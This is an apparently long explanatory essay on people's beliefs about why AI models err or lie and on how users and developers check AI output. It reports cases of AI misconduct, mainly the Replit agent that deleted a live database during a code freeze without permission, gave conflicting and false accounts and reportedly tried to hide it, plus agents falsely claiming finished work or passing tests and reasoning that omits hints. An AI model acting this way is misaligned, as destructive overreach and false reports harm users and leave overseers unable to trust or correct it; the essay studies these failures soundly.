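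People who believe that models lie attribute more to them than a wish to please. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research by Rapp and colleagues in which novices often took nonsensical answers as signs of independent behavior rather than simple mistakes. Models do make false statements about their own actions, and Shkolnikov's trading experiment lends some support to the belief that they lie. If they do, we would expect their falsehoods to serve a purpose and be hard for readers to discover. Lying is a poor explanation for errors that help nobody, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

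### When do people say that a machine lied?

People are willing to say that a machine lied if they know what it believed. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested this with a story about a hotel receptionist named Ken, who was an experienced employee in one version and an advanced robot in the other. In both versions, Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, but tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Among participants who read that she really was in her office, 92% said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot.

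For other participants, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so the statement was accidentally true. Even then, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a 1981 study by Coleman and Kay, whether people called a statement a lie likewise depended most on whether the speaker believed it, less on whether the speaker meant to deceive, and least on whether it was false. Kneer's 333 participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

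But participants knew from the story what Ken thought. Someone who reads a coding agent's false report isn't told what the agent believed, and people disagree about whether it had any belief that contradicted the report. Kneer's result shows that the everyday concept of lying can apply to machines, but not that people will apply it when a real model gets something wrong. Kneer called for replications in other settings.

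In a later experiment by Rosero and colleagues, described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read one of three stories in which a robot lied, hid an ability it had, or appeared to have an ability it lacked. Participants rated the hidden ability as the most deceptive and approved of it least. The researchers warned, in remarks published by AIhub, that real or simulated encounters with robots would probably reveal more than written stories.

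The study of ChatGPT by Zhan and colleagues comes closer to real use. They call its misleading answers "banal deception", Natale's term for when people form false beliefs because of the setting and their own mental shortcuts, without the machine intending it. Before the interviews, they surveyed 220 people in the UK and US who had all said they had received deceptive answers, so the survey can't show how common the experience is. The most frequent complaints were oversimplified answers (54%), outdated information (47%) and factual inaccuracies (40%). Only 16% reported fabricated stories. The researchers chose the word "deceptive", and many people would not call an oversimplified answer a lie.

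Asked who was responsible, half of the survey respondents named ChatGPT's designers, 21% named ChatGPT itself and 10% named users. Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT lacks consciousness and does not deceive on purpose. "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence," one said. These answers are compatible with Kneer's findings, because people can accept that a machine could lie and still doubt that ChatGPT meets the conditions for lying.

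That doubt may depend on how much of a mind people think the model has. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, though not above adults. They rated it below everything except robots on experience. Whether a news story described the model in human or computational terms made no difference. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found, in an experiment with 470 people, that short videos about language models influenced which abilities participants attributed to them. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that users' views about the minds of AI systems often differ from those of experts.

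Experts do not agree on a definition of deception either. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false, which is close to the everyday idea of a lie. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves belief out of its definition. It counts output as deceptive when the output contradicts a truth available to the model, in its training data or the conversation, and misleading the reader would help the model carry out its instructions. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, defines deception in conversation as material misrepresentation, including false statements about the system's own actions or prior work.

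Two developers using different definitions could agree on everything in the log and still disagree about whether the agent lied. For example, the *ASSERT* definition would plausibly cover the report from the agent that said "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong place, since the work was unfinished and the agent could have looked up the right destination. The definition in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* would count the report as deception only if the agent had in some sense registered that the work was unfinished.

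### The agent as a junior colleague

Professional developers often compare coding assistants to people. In *From Teacher to Colleague*, Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025) analyzed a 2024 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, focusing on 3,380 developers who had chosen one or more roles for AI tools from a list. Each step up in coding experience went with 17% higher odds of choosing "junior colleague" and 12% lower odds of choosing "teacher". More experienced developers were also more likely to reject every role on the list. Experience made no significant difference for most of the other roles, including "tool", "assistant" and "copilot".

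Zakharov and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may want a collaborator who is not necessarily reliable, while novices want instruction. This would matter for oversight because people tend to check a junior's work more than a teacher's. But the survey covered roles, not errors, and it was done before coding agents could handle tasks as large as they do now.

For *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), Dong, Sampath and colleagues interviewed 15 experienced engineers at a large technology company, most of whom used AI agents every day and had mentored junior developers. The engineers thought both agents and junior developers tend to start work too soon. Juniors may stick to the wording of a task and miss its larger purpose, and agents, as one engineer put it, carry out prompts "without thinking about other consequences".

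The engineers expected the junior to outgrow this narrowness, since juniors ask questions, pick up a team's unwritten habits and learn from code reviews. They saw the agent's narrowness as a limitation of the technology, and thought any improvement had to come from better prompts and background information. They also tended to credit the user's prompt when an agent produced a good strategy. This resembles the students' prompt theory, although the engineers applied it to success as well as failure.

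The engineers were largely right about learning. As Lin explains, ordinary use does not change what a model learned in training. The model can use a correction only while it remains in the current conversation, or if the product stores it and supplies it again later. A developer who takes the junior comparison too literally might correct a false report and expect later reports to be more honest.

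Comparing an agent to a junior developer can also mislead people about false reports. A junior developer who says the tests passed will normally remember running them, so a false claim suggests carelessness or dishonesty. An agent may write the same sentence without having run the final version, as in the *AgentSWE* case.

Studies of developers' beliefs rarely deal with false statements. Zakharov and colleagues cite Desolda and colleagues' study of developers' mental models of code-completion tools for its finding that a mismatch between a developer's mental model and the tool can lead to resistance to adopting it. Wang and colleagues conducted 21 interviews and identified four mental models of chatbots and the services around them, with privacy as a main concern. Dong and colleagues asked how agents compare with juniors, but not why an agent might report work it had not done.

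Dong and colleagues also collected evidence that is less direct but does not rely on self-reports. They analyzed 91 files of standing instructions that developers at the company had written for a coding agent. A language model labeled most of the files, and 94% of its labels were correct in the five files the researchers checked. Many of the instructions guard against particular failures. Some tell the agent to run the tests and keep working until they pass, or to ask for help when it is unsure. One requires it to record its mistakes in a "lessons learned" file, and another forbids it from starting a message with "Great" or "Certainly".

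These files show which failures developers expected or had already seen, but not what they thought caused them. A developer could reasonably tell an agent to run the tests whether they think it guesses, is careless or lies.

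## Do these beliefs change how people check?

A belief about why AI models make errors can affect whether people check an answer and how they check it. Most of the evidence is about whether they check, and much of it comes from people's own accounts of their habits. The table pairs each belief with the check it suggests. Pairings marked "inference" are based only on reasoning from the belief.

| Belief | Check it suggests | Error the check can miss | Evidence for the pairing |
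|---|---|---|---|
| The model looks up answers on the internet | None, or a look at the sources | A false report about an agent's own work | A few survey respondents gave this reason |
| Errors look wrong | Checking only suspicious answers | A plausible error | People report the habit; the belief behind it is inference |
| The model has been accurate so far | Fewer checks over time | An error on a new kind of task | Some survey respondents gave this reason |
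| The model is like a junior colleague | Reviewing its code | A missing safeguard that nobody requested | Developers describe the habit but did not consistently follow it |
| The model guesses likely words | Comparing the answer with another source, or running the code | Code that runs but gives a wrong result | Inference |
| Bad prompts cause errors | Rewording the request | An error that survives a clear request | Inference |
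| The model wants to please | Doubting agreement and reports of success | An invented fact on a neutral question | Inference |

### Why people check, and why they stop

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They matched their sample to the population on age, gender, race, region and income. Seventy percent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said it rarely does, and 2% said it never does.

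Respondents then answered an open question about whether, why and how they check the results. Of the 890 valid answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% that said "always", and 24% described checking rarely or never. A quarter of the answers mentioned cross-referencing, usually with search engines or websites, and 11% mentioned checking when something looks wrong. These last two figures are probably too low, because respondents wrote whatever came to mind, and someone who answered only "yes" may also compare sources.

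The 70% who expect mistakes are a share of all respondents, including those who never use AI, while the figures on checking cover only people who gave a valid answer to the question about checking. These figures therefore don't establish that the people who expect mistakes are the ones who check.

Many people said they check AI output because they know AI makes mistakes or because they don't trust it, and some had caught it inventing references. Others gave reasons that had little to do with AI: the work was important, they were responsible for it, or they would look stupid if it was wrong. Two people who believe the same thing about why AI makes mistakes may therefore check very differently if one is writing to a client and the other is planning a party.

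Some respondents said they skipped checks because of what they believed about the model. One trusted it because "it has access to the entire internet". Another never checked because they believed AI tools draw on data that already exists on the web. Both named the belief as their reason, which is direct evidence that a belief can lead people to skip checks. The evidence is thin, though, because Kelley and colleagues do not count how many people gave this reason, and people can be wrong about why they do things.

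Both answers are versions of the search-engine theory, one of the four mental models that Shoufan and Esmaeil found among students. But another of the survey's respondents said that AI gets its information from Reddit and other forums where anyone can post, so they looked for reputable sources that agreed with it. The theory that a model repeats the internet can evidently discourage or encourage checking, depending on how much someone trusts the internet.

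Some respondents said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool, which is how automation complacency develops. Stopping may be reasonable if the tool is accurate on the tasks they give it. The danger is that someone who has seen it summarize emails well will also trust it with medical questions. Others skipped checks because they were using AI to save time.

People can also expect AI to make mistakes and still trust it. After adjusting for how people used and felt about AI, Kelley and colleagues found that respondents who were very familiar with it had 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with those who were unfamiliar with it. A person who has used a tool for months may know that it gets many things wrong and still find it reliable for what they need. Several respondents disliked general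 warnings about mistakes and asked which kinds of answer were more reliable and how to check quickly.

### Checking only what looks wrong

The 99 people who said they check when an answer looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they know have a sensible way to save time, but it limits how many errors they can catch. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and 4 of the wrong ones look odd. Someone who investigates only the odd answers, and never makes a mistake, will catch 4 of the 10 errors. Better search skills would not help, because this person never checks the other 6.

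Language models are especially likely to produce errors that are hard to notice, because their false statements are as fluent as their true ones. When DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai, each was a plausible date. A reader would have had no reason to suspect an error without knowing the real birthday or seeing two of the answers.

Suspicion is most useful as a prompt to check when people already know the subject. An experienced nurse may notice an impossible dose that a patient would accept. But people often ask a model about things they don't know, so they have little basis for suspicion. Kelley and colleagues warn that users who wait for a suspicious result may skip verification when the output contains only errors they can't spot.

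Checking only odd-looking answers also seems to reinforce the belief that AI errors look odd. Users who do this will mostly find odd-looking errors and reasonably conclude that such errors are typical, because they never investigate the plausible-looking ones. If models improve mainly by making fewer absurd mistakes, the share of errors that look wrong could fall, and this habit would become less effective without users noticing.

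### How scientists check AI-written code

People can also check code by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed accounts by scientists who program, most of them at US universities. In the summer of 2025, each scientist described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided the result was acceptable. The researchers could classify 506 of these accounts.

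Of the scientists, 52.8% said they ran the code, 22.5% inspected its output, 19.4% read the code and 16.2% looked at a plot it produced. Another 7.5% said they compared the output with a known result, 2.8% used automated tests and 2.0% asked a colleague to review the work. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person mentioned a test suite, so they may have missed some automated tests.

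How the scientists checked depended heavily on the task. Of the 100 who had made or changed a plot, 56 judged it by looking at it. Of the 88 who had been fixing a bug, 57 ran the code, and 31 of those 57 mentioned no other check. Looking is a good way to check a bar chart's colors. Running the code is a weaker test of a bug fix, because the error message can also disappear if the program now skips the step that failed. It is weaker still for preparing data, because a program that merges two tables can run without an error and lose a tenth of the rows.

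O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks by whether they bring in independent evidence. A scientist who runs the generated code, looks at its output or asks the same model to explain it relies on what the model produced. One who calculates an answer by hand or compares the result with published figures has independent evidence. This distinction is more useful than whether a check is formal, because a quick calculation on paper may reveal an error that an elaborate set of AI-written tests repeats.

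The scientists also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result. Their confidence in evaluating the result had no reliable relationship with the checks they described. Its correlation with the number of different checks was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Confidence in evaluating the result correlated more strongly with confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task without AI (0.30).

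One possible explanation is that trust in the tool partly replaces checking. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported evaluating its output less critically. The other explanation is that short written accounts leave out many checks, which would hide a real relationship. The data don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason to ask scientists what they checked rather than rely on their confidence.

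The scientists with less than about four years of programming experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, and those with more tended to rate themselves above the tool. Yet the number and type of checks they reported hardly varied with experience. If how people rated a tool against themselves strongly determined how they checked it, we would expect their checks to differ more.

This is only indirect evidence about folk theories, because the survey had no question about why the tools make mistakes. The scientists also chose which episode to describe, and people rarely use a tool for a task they expect it to fail at. Most were using chatbots, not agents that can run and fix their own code. But their accounts suggest that circumstances can keep people from checking even when they mean to. One scientist said that the longer they worked on a piece of code, the less of it they read and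 the more they just ran it to see what happened.

### What developers say and what they do

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI tools, then observed 14 of them coding with Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. This makes it possible to compare the engineers' stated beliefs with how they worked. Most rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and the majority said they did not fully trust it with security-sensitive work.

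Each engineer then chose a task, such as adding a feature, setting up a project or fixing a bug. The instructions did not mention security, although each task raised security questions. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt. (One passage of the study says 12 of the 14 left it out.) Only two caught a security problem. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or expressed satisfaction with output that still had flaws.

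One of the two successful engineers had asked the agent to let users update their profiles. The agent's code identified the user by an ID number in the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's number. The engineer saw immediately that the code never checked who was making the request. The other engineer was fixing a file-upload bug and, after the first repair, asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised a risk of denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a server with requests, and the engineer admitted they hadn't thought of it.

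Several engineers compared AI to a junior colleague whose work they had to review, and these engineers described more careful habits in the interview. However, they did not consistently ask for secure code once they started working. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the comparison influences how engineers describe their practice more reliably than how they work. The comparison may also direct attention to the wrong place, because reviewing a junior's code usually means reading what is there, and the flaw in the profile feature was a missing check.

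The study had only fourteen participants, and they had little reason to worry about the safety of code that nobody would use. One engineer who was satisfied with the output said he would not have been in his real job. On the other hand, the interview had just reminded everyone of security, which should have made them more careful than usual. Bappy and colleagues report that neither experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who caught the flaws, but with only two successes, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

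Beliefs did seem to affect what the engineers were willing to hand over. One chose the project setup because he would give such work to AI "without any thought", but said he would not trust it to debug. Another had taken away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he had not intended. Distrust can lead people to delegate less as well as check more, so a researcher who looked only at how these engineers reviewed finished code would miss this caution.

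### Distrust and checking in developer surveys

Surveys of developers cover far more people, but their questions make it hard to compare distrust with behavior. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025, 46% of respondents to the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* offered a different set of answers, and 14,304 people chose as follows:

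| Trust in AI output at work, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that the share of respondents who expressed some trust in AI rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year. The comparison is unreliable because the answer choices changed. Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks counts toward the 87%, but might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025. Our World in Data notes that the respondents also aren't a random sample, since frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

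The new answers are still more useful than a single rating of trust because they show that many developers say their trust depends on the task and on how easily they can check the result. But a developer could say they trust output "when I can easily verify it" because they check every result, or because they feel reassured that they could.

The survey's evidence on sources has the same problem. About 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources, and Stack Overflow presents this as the way users verify answers. But a citation helps with checking only if someone opens it and reads whether it supports the claim. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, the company's announcement of the findings, reports that 16% of people said they were visiting the site more often to check the source of AI answers. This is closer to a measure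 of behavior, although it is also self-reported.

The announcement also partly supports the idea that developers show caution in which tasks they give to AI. About 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Distrust could explain this difference, but so could company rules and the limits of the tools.

The figures that most directly suggest a gap between distrust and checking come from Sonar, a company that sells code verification software. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code report and found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it to the project's history. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% did not fully trust the code and still did not always verify it, because 52% did not always verify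 it and at most 4% fully trusted it.

Even so, this gap does not by itself show that developers check too little, because "fully trust" and "always verify" are both extreme standards. A developer might trust AI with simple changes, doubt it on difficult ones and check accordingly, as Lee and See recommend. That developer would neither fully trust AI nor always verify its output. The survey would reveal a problem only if it showed that developers skip checks on the changes they distrust.

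Vendors also have an interest in the answer. Sonar reports that users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code, but companies that buy such tools may already have been more careful. Sonar's newer *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports that AI accounts for 65% of committed code and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. This is plausible, but it also supports the case for buying verification software.

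A November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders gives similar evidence, though CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. If these answers are roughly right, many developers who skip a check may doubt the code but lack the time to review it. Changing their beliefs about AI would then do little unless they also had more time for review.

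### Linking beliefs to the errors people catch

Most of these findings come from self-reports, and the few links between attitudes and checking are correlations. Even a strong correlation between distrust and checking would be hard to interpret, because people who check often will find more errors and may trust AI less as a result. Several people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they had become wary after finding mistakes.

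Studies that follow people at work avoid some of these problems but tend to leave out beliefs. For *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues had 76 participants complete a programming task and label recordings of their own screens. Those who used AI focused more on evaluating and verifying results than those who worked without it. But the researchers put people who rarely or never used AI for programming in the group without it, so the groups differed from the start. The study also did not focus on why participants thought AI makes mistakes.

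Other research measures attitudes but not whether people catch errors. Shah, Rexin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students through a lecture on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and a 10-day project. The students' trust rose on average, and some attributed this to learning how language models work. The lecture also included demonstrations and practice, so its effect on their beliefs is hard to isolate. More trust could have made the students better calibrated or more careless, and the trust surveys could not show which.

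None of these studies scored people's beliefs about AI error and compared those scores with how accurately they detected errors. Bappy and colleagues came closest, but they had too few participants to test whether any particular belief helped. In a better test, researchers would ask people why and where they expect a model to fail, give them work containing known errors, and count the errors they catch and the correct work they reject. To find out whether beliefs cause any difference in accuracy, researchers would also have to change the beliefs of a randomly chosen group.

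## Does asking a model to explain or check itself help?

Many users check a model's work by asking it if it is sure, why it did something, or whether it really ran the tests. In Shoufan and Esmaeil's study, 30% of the students' comments on verification described going back to the same model.

Asking people to explain themselves works fairly well. A colleague who deleted a file can usually remember doing it and give a reason, and a change of story is a useful clue. Asking a model to explain itself in the same way implies a belief that it remembers its reasons and can report them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers. A few strongly disagreed, including one who said that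 ChatGPT gives answers that look like explanations because people find those useful.

The theory is partly right about coding agents. An agent's conversation usually contains the commands it ran and their results, so the agent can often report correctly what it did. But it has no separate record of why it did it. When a user asks why, the model writes a new answer from the conversation so far, including the user's question, and that answer may be just a plausible story. The models in Shkolnikov's experiment gave such an answer when they named a "secret choice" they had never made.

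### The Replit incident

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* recounts that on July 17 he complained on X that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day", including about a test. The next day he posted that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission.

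The agent gave more than one account of what had happened. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message from the agent reporting that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. The agent later wrote that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, when Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, the agent said yes and listed its violations. Asked to score the disaster, it gave itself 95 out of 100.

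Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, so the confession was true on that point. The agent's explanation is more doubtful because, by its own account, the database already looked empty before it ran the command that supposedly emptied it. An earlier command might have deleted the data, or a faulty query might have made a full database look empty. Further questions to the agent could not have settled which explanation was right, but logs of the commands and the database's activity might have.

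The agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the data. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin credited the rollback. Masad explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Users could have checked the agent's claim in Replit's quick-start guide, which, as The Stack points out, stated that a rollback also reverts database changes.

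Lemkin had called the agent a liar before the deletion, so the questioning did not create that belief, though it seems to have supplied some of the details. SaaStr's later account repeats that the agent "panicked" after seeing empty results and adds that it tried to conceal the deletion. The account also lists the missing documentation among the causes, which would make the claim about recovery a bad guess rather than a lie. Lemkin asked on X both why Replit had "lied" and why it did not know how the feature worked.

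He later told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that if he had known this, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found it was wrong. But he already distrusted the agent when it told him the data was gone, and he seems to have believed it anyway. A challenge would have helped only if it had led someone to open the guide or try the rollback. An agent without the documentation might have repeated its claim or reversed it under pressure, and neither answer would have shown whether the data could be recovered.

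### Repeating the question

Asking the same question again can expose a guess. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Repeating the question works best in a new conversation, which contains neither the model's first answer nor any sign of the user's doubt. If a model changes its answer after "are you sure?", it may only be responding to that doubt, so the change is weaker evidence that the first answer was wrong.

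Consistent answers are less informative than conflicting ones. If a model guesses a birthday at random, two answers will match only about once in 365 times. But if a model states a common misconception 90% of the time, two answers will both contain it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

People may nonetheless find repetition reassuring. Kim and colleagues had their 16 participants answer three questions with ChatGPT, then revisit them with follow-up prompts, such as telling it that it was wrong and should try again. In 44 of 47 cases, participants submitted the same answer both times; in the other three, they replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Yet their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8, and one reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The study was small, and some of the prompts asked for sources or explanations. One participant, however,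 noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it about the individual facts and reached the right answer.

### Asking for confidence

Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly.

When a model reports how confident it is, low confidence is more informative than high confidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* suggests asking chatbots how confident they are about important questions, and treats low stated confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. High stated confidence is a poor guide if the model is usually overconfident. Users can check for overconfidence by tallying how often the model is right, since about 90% of the answers it rates as 90%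 certain should be correct.

OpenAI has tried to make models' reports about themselves more reliable by training one to produce "confessions" of bad behavior. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, which quotes MIT Technology Review, explains that the researchers rewarded the model only for honesty in its confessions and did not penalize it for what it admitted. The early results were promising, though other researchers question how far to trust even a model trained this way. Even an honest confession would leave out any mistake the model had not detected. The Replit agent, for example, lacked the documentation and may have had no sign that its claim about rollbacks was false.

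### Asking for explanations and sources

Asking for an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a second study, Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional AI model called Theta. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta answered four of the eight correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

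| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations on their own made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, which is mostly a change in response bias. Sources on their own made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which improved sensitivity.

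Theta was wrong half the time, much more often than current models are on most factual questions. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had responded the same way, they would have been most accurate with both explanations and sources (about 74%, compared with 69% for sources alone). Explanations therefore help when the model is usually right, but they make its remaining errors harder to catch.

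The researchers made the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct, and it produced a paragraph of supporting detail every time. When a model can argue for either answer, its explanation gives the user little reason to believe the one it defends.

An explanation does give a careful reader something to check. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so other differences between the questions may explain some of this gap.

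Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which would account for part of the difference.

All the links in this study were real, and most led to accurate information, so opening links would help less with a model that invents references. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that as tasks became denser, the people evaluating models' answers relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass.

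### Reading the displayed reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products display it. This text is more promising than an explanation requested afterwards because it can influence the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

One way to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to add a hint to the question, for instance that an expert favors answer B. If the hint changes the answer, the stated reasoning should mention it. Young tried six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, individual models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are sensitive to method, since three ways of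 classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. Reading the reasoning can evidently reveal influences that the answer leaves out, but it can also miss an influence completely. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates a case in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

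Even when the reasoning influences the answer, readers may misjudge which parts matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning that two models had written for simple math problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change the marked one. They were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

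In one problem, a man runs 60-meter sprints, and the marked sentence gives the length of each sprint. A reader might pick the earlier sentence that stated this distance, but the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The model presumably didn't need the earlier sentence because the question also gave the distance. The test is therefore hard, and it did not measure whether people could spot mistakes, since a reader can see that a sum is wrong without knowing which sentence led to it.

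Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered by having the model continue from that step 50 times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a wrong sign, which raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was possible. Training improved them considerably on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on reasoning that ended in a right one.

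Displayed reasoning is still worth reading. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that readable reasoning lets people monitor models for signs of bad intent. A developer learns something important if an agent writes that it will skip a failing test, but much less if it writes nothing of the kind.

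A stated reason also implies a prediction that users can test. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the factor that a model gave as decisive in its reasoning, then checking whether its behavior changes accordingly. For example, if an agent cites the license as its reason for rejecting a software library, a developer could ask again in a new conversation and change only the license. If the agent still rejects the library, the license was probably not the deciding factor.

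### Asking for evidence

Challenging an agent can expose an error if the agent responds by rechecking its files or logs. The agents found their mistakes this way in Yang and colleagues' cases of the missing database tables and the pull request that never updated.

Users should therefore distinguish between asking for an account and asking for evidence they can inspect. "Did you run the tests?" asks for an account, and an agent can answer yes without having run them. If a developer tells the agent to run the tests on the final version and save the full output, the developer can open that output and see which tests ran and whether they passed. The output should come directly from the testing tool, because an agent can get a summary wrong as easily as any other claim. Lemkin had complained of fake reports the day before he posted about the deletion. When he wanted to know whether his data was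 recoverable, the agent could offer only its account, but the quick-start guide and the rollback feature could have given him evidence.

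## Why do developers approve a coding agent's actions without reading them?

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act. The prompt shows the developer the exact command, such as one that installs a package or deletes a folder. This is better evidence than the agent's own account of its work, because the developer sees the action itself before it can do harm. But the prompt only helps developers who read it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, which makes the agent.

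The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt might approve just as many. It is harder to tell what users do when a command is dangerous.

### How repeated success weakens checking

Psychologists studied automation complacency in factories and cockpits long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators also monitor controls poorly once they have worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without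 noticing what they are. Developers can approve a coding agent's actions with even less attention, since they only have to click a button.

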